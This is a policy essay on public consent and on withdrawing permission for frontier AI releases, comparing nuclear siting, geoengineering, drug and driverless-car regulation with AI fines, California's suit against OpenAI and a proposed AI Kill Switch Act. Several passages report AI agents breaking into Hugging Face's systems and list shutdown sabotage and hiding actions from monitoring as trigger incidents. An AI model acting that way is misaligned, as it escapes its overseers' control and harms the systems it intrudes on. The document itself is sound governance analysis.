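In Finland, a company that wants to build a major nuclear facility needs the municipality's agreement early in the process, and the national government can't override a refusal. The waste company Posiva studied several sites and chose Eurajoki, a municipality on the west coast that already had two reactors. Its council voted 20 to 7 in favour in January 2000, and Finland's parliament approved the plan the following year by 159 votes to 3. The national nuclear regulator assesses safety separately, so the councillors did not have to judge the geology. Eurajoki collects property tax from the nuclear plants, and many residents knew people who worked there. The municipality's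 veto applied only to a single early decision, so a later council that changes its mind can't withdraw consent.

In 2010, Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization invited communities to volunteer to host a nuclear waste site, and 22 came forward. Each could drop out until it had signed a final agreement. In November 2024 the organisation chose a site in north-western Ontario after the town of Ignace and the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation agreed. Ignace's agreement is worth about C$170 million over several decades. The money gives the town a share of the benefit, but critics could reasonably call it undue influence on a small community in need of funds. It is also hard to say who should have had a vote. The site is around 40 kilometres from Ignace, and another First Nation, Eagle Lake, went to court because it considers the site part of its territory and had not agreed.

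The United States gave Nevada the right to object to a nuclear waste repository, but Congress could override the objection. In 1987 Congress made Yucca Mountain, about 100 miles from Las Vegas, the only site it would consider. Nevada's governor formally objected in April 2002, and both houses of Congress overrode him within three months. Nevada kept fighting the project in court and in Washington, where one of its senators, Harry Reid, became majority leader. The Obama administration abandoned the project in 2010. Yucca Mountain has still received no waste, and the federal government has paid electricity companies more than $10 billion in damages for failing to take their waste.

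Three countries are too few to prove that asking for consent is faster than imposing a decision. Finland is small, its people trust their regulators, and Eurajoki was used to nuclear power. But Nevada's experience undermines the usual argument for overriding local people, that doing so lets the project go ahead.

### A balloon over Kiruna

Harvard scientists designed the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) to study how particles behave high in the atmosphere, where enough of them might cool the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space. The Harvard Crimson (2021) reported that the first flight, planned for June 2021 near Kiruna in northern Sweden, would have tested the balloon and its equipment without releasing any particles. The researchers and their advisory committee had planned to consult the public only once the tests involved particles, according to *An Indigenous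 Group’s Objection to Geoengineering Spurs a Debate About Social Justice*.

Kiruna is in the homeland of the Saami, the Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia. They learned about the flight from a campaign group, according to *Dimming the midnight sun?* (2023). The Saami Council and Swedish environmental organisations objected in their *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* that nobody had consulted the Saami or Swedish society at large, and warned that the technology could have catastrophic consequences.

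The council had no legal veto, but Harvard's advisory committee recommended suspending flights in Sweden (The Watchers, 2021), and the state-owned Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight on 31 March 2021. The research team suspended the whole project in 2023, and Harvard announced its end in March 2024 (Shaw and Stock, in *An Update on SCoPEx*). The SCoPEx Advisory Committee (2024) advised the team to consult people near any future launch site before a flight of any kind.

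An Australian experiment suggests that the result could have been different. Scientists who wanted to brighten clouds over the Great Barrier Reef got the consent of the local Indigenous organisation, and one of its observers took part in the test. But a local body's agreement doesn't always show that the community has agreed. When a company fertilised the ocean off Haida Gwaii in British Columbia, one of the islands' two Haida band councils had approved the project, but many Haida thought the council did not speak for them.

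Of these cases, the Kiruna dispute is the closest to deploying a frontier model. The balloon posed little danger to anyone nearby. The Saami Council mainly objected to the technology the research might lead to, which would affect everyone on Earth. People in a country threatened by extreme heat might have wanted the research to continue, but they had no say. A local community can reasonably refuse to host an experiment, but it can't give or refuse consent to the technology on behalf of the world.

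### Hearings that rarely stop a reactor

Most American licensing systems give people a hearing but leave the decision with the agency. When a company applies to build or run a nuclear reactor, people can ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a formal hearing. They must show that the reactor may affect their interests and raise at least one specific dispute about the application, with evidence. Not wanting to live near a reactor isn't sufficient grounds for a hearing.

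Opponents have very rarely won outright. In January 1984 a licensing board refused an operating licence for the nearly finished Byron nuclear plant in Illinois because it doubted the quality of the construction. An appeal board reopened the case, and the plant got its licence later that year.

The Shoreham plant on Long Island also got a full licence, in 1989, but it never sold electricity commercially. Suffolk County had decided in 1983 that the area could not be evacuated safely, and refused to take part in emergency planning. New York State also opposed the plant and eventually made a deal with the owner to take over the plant and close it. The county and the state had far more influence than people at a hearing because they could withhold things the owner needed.

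Hearings are still useful, although they let the public give input rather than consent. They can make a company answer questions on the record, and Byron's owner had to produce more evidence about its contractors' work. The secret American framework for reviewing frontier models gives the public no such opportunity.

### What a worldwide release lacks

Consent worked best where somebody could identify the people exposed, give them useful information, let them refuse or withdraw, and offer them a share of the benefit. The table compares the cases on three of these points.

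| Decision | Who is exposed | Can they withdraw? | What might they gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drug trial | People who have signed up | At any time | A better treatment |
| Emergency trial | Anyone in the area who needs urgent treatment | Afterwards, or through their family | Survival |
| Waste repository | People near the site and the transport routes | The community can, until it commits itself | Jobs, taxes and payments |
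| Modified mosquitoes | Residents of the release area | Not individually, but officials can stop the releases | Fewer mosquitoes and less disease |
| Model on the developer's servers | Potentially anyone in the world | Not individually, but the developer can switch it off | Cheaper services or better defences, for some |
| Open-weight model | Potentially anyone in the world | No, and nobody can recall the copies | The same, plus free use of the model |

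The lack of a bounded community is the hardest problem. Local people can still control particular uses of a model. For example, a city could refuse to let a developer test agents on its water system, but it couldn't decide whether the developer released the model.

Information is easier to provide, but people can't learn more than the developer and the regulator know. An asthma patient can be told how many people in earlier trials had side effects, but nobody can reliably estimate the chance that a new model will help start an epidemic. Officials may also classify the most useful evidence. But people don't need to understand every test if they can rely on an independent body to interpret the results, as Eurajoki's councillors relied on the nuclear regulator.

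People can keep the right to withdraw consent only as a group. A representative body could have the power to order a shutdown like that of Fable 5. This power would be useless against published weights, so the body would need much better evidence before agreeing to an open-weight release.

Before releasing a model that finds software flaws, a developer could give hospitals and small utilities free access to it and pay for engineers to fix the flaws. This wouldn't require a new law, and it would make the release fairer by sharing the benefit with people who would otherwise bear only the risk. It wouldn't amount to consent, because the developer would still decide whether to release the model and the public couldn't refuse.

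### What Americans tell pollsters

Many polls suggest that Americans want stricter rules for AI. In February 2026, 63% of adults told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% were not sure (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). When the Associated Press and the research centre NORC polled Americans that autumn, 64% said "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Those answers add up to 99%, so almost nobody was recorded as unsure. Some people probably have no settled view and choose an answer when a pollster asks.

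Poll results vary more on slowing AI development. In a Reuters/Ipsos online poll of 1,277 adults in September 2026, 55% said slowing it would be a good thing and 13% said it would be bad (The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). A few days later, Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 adults, and 77% wanted development to slow down or pause so that people could assess the safety of powerful systems. The Reuters/Ipsos question, as reported, didn't mention this purpose, and about a third of respondents were unsure or didn't answer.

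Support for stopping AI development depends heavily on the alternatives:

- In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause, 64% of adults wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe.
- Quinnipiac also let people choose a slowdown, and only 30% chose a pause, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.
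- In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. A temporary ban on more powerful systems beat no regulation by 63% to 17%, but lost to compulsory safety standards by 66% to 21% (AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026)).

The same ban was therefore supported by 63% or 21% of voters, depending on the alternative. The institute also found that 57% supported banning local data centres when the alternative was a data centre without special rules for AI, but 38% did when it was one with safeguards. When Quinnipiac asked simply about a new data centre in people's own community, 72% opposed it, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026).

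Support for review before release is more consistent. Voters polled by the institute preferred required review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. In a Verasight poll of 1,690 adults that same month, 89% backed independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% would let the federal government block a system found to pose a risk (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026). The 65% figure comes from a question that made people choose between two policies, while the higher figures come from questions about a single proposal with no stated downside.

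The University of Maryland came closest to giving people the information that consent requires. In summer 2025, its researchers gave 1,202 adults a briefing and ten arguments about a rule that would require AI programs to pass tests before general use (Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). Majorities found all ten arguments convincing, including the five against the rule, each of which convinced between 59% and 69%. Even so, 79% supported the rule at the end and 20% opposed it. But the question concerned programs that make decisions about matters such as loans and jobs, and people might answer differently about a model that is good at hacking.

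### Why a poll is not consent

A patient who signs a consent form agrees to a particular treatment, and her decision affects what happens to her. Someone who tells Pew that AI is moving too fast hasn't approved or refused any model, and the developer can carry on whatever the result. Respondents usually get no evidence about any model, can't ask questions and can't withdraw their answers later. The pollster also chooses the answer options, and that choice can triple the measured support for a ban.

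Many people know they lack the information to decide. When Verasight asked people whether they would trust the government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. That is a sensible answer from someone who hasn't seen the test results, but it means officials can't treat the answers of the other 44% as the public's verdict on the model.

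All these polls also covered only Americans. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with about one in six South Koreans. If a worldwide majority ever approved a model, many countries would probably disagree.

Polls are better evidence of public consent to a law than to the release of a particular model. Large majorities in both parties want some kind of review before release, which weakens the claim that Americans have accepted the present system by leaving it in place. A legislator can reasonably rely on these polls when voting for an approval law. The November 2026 elections are harder to interpret. Wiblin thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash that gave Democrats large majorities, so most people probably voted mainly on other issues.

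### What citizens' assemblies have produced

A citizens' assembly avoids some weaknesses of a poll. Organisers choose people at random, give them time to question experts and ask them to agree on recommendations. In November 2026 about 150 people from all 27 EU countries finished a three-month panel on strengthening democracy, which covered AI among other topics. They gave the European Commission 23 recommendations, which will "inform" its work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. The panel had no say over whether any company could release a model.

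In June 2026, the UK's medicines regulator published the results of public discussions about AI in healthcare. A strong theme was that regulators should keep checking how well a system works after hospitals start using it (MHRA, 2026). This is useful advice about the conditions to attach to a permit, and a government commission was due to take it into account, but it does not amount to public consent.

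In 2023 Anthropic invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot's behaviour, then trained a small experimental model on the resulting principles. The participants influenced how that model behaved, but Anthropic didn't ask them whether it should release its next model.

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes giving a citizens' body more power. A council of 100 randomly chosen Americans would study AI for three months and then select three "constitutions", documents that set out the values a model should follow. Developers seeking federal contracts for their models would have to adopt one. They could still ignore the council and sell to everyone else, so the council would influence the market but could not stop a release.

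A legislature could let a panel of randomly chosen citizens delay a model's release. The panel would hear from the developer, the auditors and people likely to be exposed, including foreigners. A two-thirds vote against the release would postpone it for 60 days while elected representatives decided what to do. The representatives would keep the final decision because randomly chosen citizens have no authority to consent on behalf of everyone else. A panel that met for every update would soon run out of volunteers, so it could meet only for models that pose a serious new danger, or before an open-weight release.

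## Whether permission is withdrawn when conditions are broken

A developer will take the conditions for a release seriously, whoever sets them, only if it stands to lose more by breaking them than by keeping them. An authority can increase that loss by fining the developer or withdrawing its permission. In 2023 and 2024, regulators did both to a driverless-taxi company in California, and losing its permits hurt the company far more than the fines.

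### How Cruise lost its permits

Cruise, a driverless-car company owned mostly by General Motors (GM), needed permission from two California agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means opening the cars to the public. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them. On 10 August 2023 the commission voted 3–1 to let Cruise and its rival Waymo charge for driverless rides at any hour throughout San Francisco. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet during the investigation, and the company agreed.

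On the night of 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, with the woman still underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, they showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and did not mention that it had moved again. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, later concluded that staff had tried to play all of it, but a bad internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it properly. Staff had also decided to play the video without explaining it, so they never told the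 officials about the dragging. The DMV heard about it from another agency and got the full video on 13 October.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits with immediate effect. It found that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Either finding was enough to suspend the permits, so the DMV didn't have to identify exactly what was wrong with the software first. It let Cruise keep its permit to test with safety drivers.

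In 2024, Cruise paid fines of $112,500 to the utilities commission, $1.5 million to the federal vehicle-safety agency and $500,000 in a federal criminal case, in which it admitted filing a false report. The three fines together were less than GM's average daily loss on Cruise in 2023, when it lost more than $2 billion on the company.

The suspension stopped Cruise from earning fares in its main market and from collecting the driverless miles it needed to improve its cars, but Cruise still had to pay its engineers. Two days after losing the permits, it halted driverless service in the rest of the country. Its chief executive resigned in November, and it cut about a quarter of its staff in December. Waymo kept its permits and expanded. Cruise never got its California driverless permits back, and in December 2024 GM stopped funding the taxi service, on which it had spent more than $10 billion.

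GM blamed the cost of expanding and growing competition, and Cruise had been losing money long before the crash. The suspension was therefore not the only cause, but it set Cruise back a year against a well-funded rival.

California has since added or proposed milder measures. Under a 2024 law that took effect in July 2026, police can give a company a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule, and the company must forward it to the DMV. In 2025 the DMV also proposed rules that would let it limit the size of a company's fleet, or where, how fast or in what weather its cars may drive. Such rules would let the DMV order a cut like the one in August 2023, when it needed Cruise's agreement to halve the company's fleet.

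### Two regulators that waited

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can order a reactor to shut down, but it chose not to at Davis-Besse in Ohio. In August 2001, after another plant had found cracks in the metal tubes that pass through a reactor's lid, the NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect theirs by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's operator, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a refuelling stop at the end of March 2002. The plant's licence allowed no leakage through these tubes, and NRC staff suspected a leak. They drafted a shutdown order but never issued it, and agreed to let the reactor run until 16 February.

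In March, workers discovered that acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a stainless-steel lining, about three-eighths of an inch thick, was holding back the high-pressure water. The NRC later estimated the chance of core damage during the previous year at about 6 in 1,000, which is very high for a reactor.

The NRC's inspector general concluded that the wish to spare FirstEnergy expense had strongly influenced the decision. He also found that the agency had, in effect, demanded absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant, although it could have acted if it lacked reasonable assurance of safety. The NRC's chairman disputed these findings. An applicant for a reactor licence has to show that the reactor is safe. If the inspector general was right, officials acted as if the burden of proof had passed to them once Davis-Besse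 was running.

FirstEnergy's neglect kept the reactor shut for two years, which cost the company about $600 million in repairs and replacement power. The NRC fined it $5.45 million, the agency's largest fine at the time, and the company paid another $28 million to settle a criminal case.

Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, stayed on sale much longer after a trial failed to show that it worked. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in February 2011 because, in an earlier trial, about 37% of the women who took it gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those on placebo. The approval required the manufacturer to complete a second trial. Its results, reported in 2019, showed almost no difference. Of about 1,700 women, 11.0% of those on Makena and 11.5% of those on placebo gave birth before 35 weeks.

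The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawal in October 2020, but the manufacturer was entitled to a hearing and could keep selling Makena until the agency made a final decision. The hearing took place in October 2022, and the FDA withdrew approval in April 2023, twelve years after granting it and four years after the second trial's results.

Some caution was reasonable, because the women in the first trial had been at higher risk than most of those in the second, and the manufacturer argued that the drug might still help women like them. Outside advisers favoured withdrawal by only 9 votes to 7 in 2019, but by 14 to 1 in 2022. Approval had also slowed the second trial. American women could get Makena from their doctors and had little reason to join a study that might give them a placebo, so most participants had to come from other countries.

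Delay cost Cruise money because its cars were off the road, but it made money for Makena's manufacturer. Congress sped up withdrawals in December 2022 by simplifying the FDA's procedure for drugs with accelerated approval. An AI developer would have an even stronger reason to prolong a hearing like Makena's, because it could replace the model before the hearing ended.

### What the AI fines amount to

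California doesn't require frontier developers to have a permit, so officials can't suspend one. The state enforces SB 53 with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

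The table shows how long a hypothetical developer with revenue of $70 billion a year would take to earn the amount of the maximum fine under each law.

| Law | Maximum fine | Time needed to earn it at $70 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | About 8 minutes |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | About 23 minutes |
| EU AI Act | 3% of the previous year's turnover | About 11 days, if turnover was the same the year before |

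If Illinois could fine as heavily as New York under SB 315, a repeat offender would owe the three states $7 million for one violation in each, or about 53 minutes of revenue. Only the EU's maximum fine rises with a company's turnover, but it is based on the previous year's turnover, so it lags when a company is growing fast. If that turnover had been $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, which the company would now take in in about three days.

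The state fines would hurt smaller developers more. A company with annual revenue of just over $500 million, the threshold for the heavier duties, takes in $3 million in about two days. Fines for multiple violations can also add up, and a court case can expose embarrassing documents. But if a large developer could bring in $100 million by skipping an assessment that its own safety framework requires and launching a month early, a $1 million fine wouldn't deter it, even if the state were certain to find out.

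### California's suit against OpenAI

The DMV took 22 days after the crash to suspend Cruise's permits. California sued OpenAI four months after the break-in at Hugging Face, and it still needs a judge to act. The California Attorney General relies on two general laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state says OpenAI broke it by misleading the public about its safeguards and by letting agents into other people's systems. The other is an 1872 public nuisance statute, which the state usually uses against things like polluted water. California argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, IBTimes UK reported.

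California wants court orders changing how OpenAI works, the return of money obtained through unfair competition, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the suit would force OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure testing environments. A judge could therefore impose conditions like those a permit would have contained.

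The penalty will depend on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted one violation per defendant for each of the 80 losses of control that OpenAI reported to the state, the total for the two named defendants would be $400,000. But in 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation. The total was that high because the company had circulated the marketing so widely. OpenAI could therefore owe much more for misleading statements about safety than for the break-ins.

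OpenAI objected that the state had singled it out. It also told the Associated Press that since the attack it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against instructions. But in its complaint, the state says OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

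SB 53 would have been a poor basis for this suit because it probably didn't require OpenAI to report the break-in, and it provides for fines rather than court orders. The general laws don't depend on whether OpenAI had released the model or anyone had died. Other states have used similar laws against OpenAI. Florida's earlier suit, over harm to ChatGPT users, alleged deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

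The disadvantage of general law is that nobody knows in advance what it requires. A judge will have to decide after the fact, without a statutory standard, how secure a test environment should have been. Nuisance cases can also take decades. Californian counties and cities sued lead paint makers in 2000 and settled for $305 million in 2019. A judge could order interim changes at OpenAI much sooner, but only if the state persuades the court that waiting would be harmful.

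A coalition of state attorneys general had already asked OpenAI to stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until the company could show that the testing was safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. This was close to a suspension and would put the burden of proof on the developer, as a permit does, but OpenAI was free to refuse.

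California also has a lot to lose if its AI companies struggle. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reported that the state had attracted $366 billion in venture capital for the industry in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money had helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The attorney general still sued, but a governor with the power to shut down a leading developer's main product might find that power harder to use, because the state would quickly lose tax revenue.

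### Customers, copies and rivals

Few people depended on Cruise, and its passengers could take a Waymo, a taxi or a bus instead. Withdrawing a widely used AI model would disrupt far more people. If a hospital used a model to summarise patients' records and check prescriptions for dangerous combinations, and the government switched it off, doctors would have to do this work by hand and some patients might come to harm. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raised the same worry about businesses that rely on a model.

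Suspending a model becomes harder the longer customers have relied on it. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for 18 days, the export order had come soon after the release, and customers could return to older models. If a model has been in use for two years, a hospital might have rebuilt its procedures around it. The developer then has a strong argument against suspension, even if it broke the conditions on purpose. Officials who expect to give in to this argument can't credibly threaten to suspend the model.

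The authority can't withdraw an open-weight model once it has been released. It can order the developer to take down the files, and perhaps order hosting platforms and cloud companies to do the same. Most law-abiding businesses would then stop using the model, and newcomers would have more trouble finding it. But anyone who already has the weights could keep running them on their own computers and give copies to others. Meta said in March 2025 that its Llama models had passed a billion downloads, though that figure probably includes many repeats.

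A drug recall isn't perfect, but pharmacies can send back their stock and any leftover pills eventually expire, whereas the published weights of an AI model don't. The developer can publish a safer version, but it can't make anyone install it, and a criminal would have good reason to keep the old one. Users can also train the safeguards out of their copy. An authority can still punish the developer, for example by refusing permission for its next model. That would make other developers more careful, but it wouldn't make the published model any less dangerous.

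Suspending a model may also send its users to a foreign one. The Center for American Progress notes that China's DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also make advanced models. An American regulator can't suspend those worldwide. If a Chinese model is nearly as good at finding software flaws, suspending an American one does little to stop attackers, though its customers can easily switch. Suspending an American model that is far ahead removes a real danger but leaves its customers without an equivalent.

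The argument about rivals is weaker when a developer has lied to its regulator, because the suspension is then partly meant to make the next developer tell the truth, and that works whether or not attackers can find another model. To suspend Cruise, the DMV did not need to show that San Francisco's streets would be safer with whatever people used instead.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill backed by Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require some AI developers to have the technical ability to stop a model from running, block particular users or shut the model down before the need arises. It would cover AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, if a company offers them to outsiders through a hosted service or similar connection and earns at least $500 million a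 year from them.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. Such an incident could be:

- a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, or hiding its abilities or actions from monitoring;
- unintended conduct by a model that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- a loss of control, which the bill defines as a model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

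The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would carry it out, preserve the weights and records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied, which officials would then check. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

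Under this procedure, delay would cost the developer money, as it did Cruise. But the bill sets no end date for an order, whereas the FRONTIER Act would limit a provisional order to 45 days. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* points out that the Trump administration would decide when to use the power. The definition of loss of control is broad enough to include an agent that books the wrong flight, so a hostile official could nearly always find an incident to act on. A time limit and a higher threshold for a complete shutdown would reduce this danger without slowing the first response.

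The bill allows fines of up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A developer with $70 billion in revenue takes in about $192 million a day, so it could pay the higher fine and keep nearly 90% of its revenue. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, and executives who ignored the court could go to jail, which would probably deter them more than the fine.

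Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that the government was very unlikely to be able to use the bill quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion. He also expects companies to meet only the government's minimum instead of competing on safety. He is probably right about speed, since the attack on Hugging Face was over before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. A shutdown order is more useful for preventing the next attack. His other worry applies to any minimum standard, and is a reason to set the standard high and revise it often.

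The bill has two large gaps. It apparently would not cover companies that publish a model's weights without hosting the model for customers, or models that developers use only internally. Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year and consider how developers make weights available, so it might try to close the first gap. Even then, it could only order companies to switch off the copies they control.

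### Smaller and earlier suspensions

Officials are more likely to use a power that does limited damage. If a model's agents have been breaking into networks, the authority could order the developer to disconnect them from the internet but let hospitals keep using the model to check prescriptions. The Kill Switch Act would have Homeland Security consider graduated responses like this, including moving customers to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. An earlier version may have the same flaw, so the developer would need to test the replacement in advance, and hospitals would need to practise using it.

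Another option is to let existing customers, such as the hospital, keep using the model but stop the company from growing. If a developer hides the results of a safety test but the model doesn't seem to pose an immediate danger, the authority could bar the developer from signing up new customers or releasing its next model until outside investigators had seen all its results. Developers replace their models every few months, so a company that missed one release could lose its lead, as Cruise did when it lost a year. This penalty would also work against a developer of open-weight models if it had another model to release.

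Staged release makes withdrawal easier because fewer people depend on the model in the early stages. If something goes wrong while 200 vetted companies are using it, the authority can withdraw it without disrupting the health service. If the problem appears after general release, the authority can move the model back one stage, which removes anonymous users' access without cutting off vetted hospitals. For open-weight models, the developer could offer the model through its own servers for several months before publishing the weights, because nobody can withdraw the model after that.

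Each stage's permission could also expire unless the developer shows that it has kept the conditions. This would give the developer a strong reason to submit its evidence on time, whereas Makena's manufacturer could keep selling the drug while the dispute continued. But permissions might also lapse because an understaffed regulator was slow. To protect customers from such delays, a lapse could stop only new sign-ups, and the regulator would have to make a separate decision, with reasons a court could review, before cutting off existing users.
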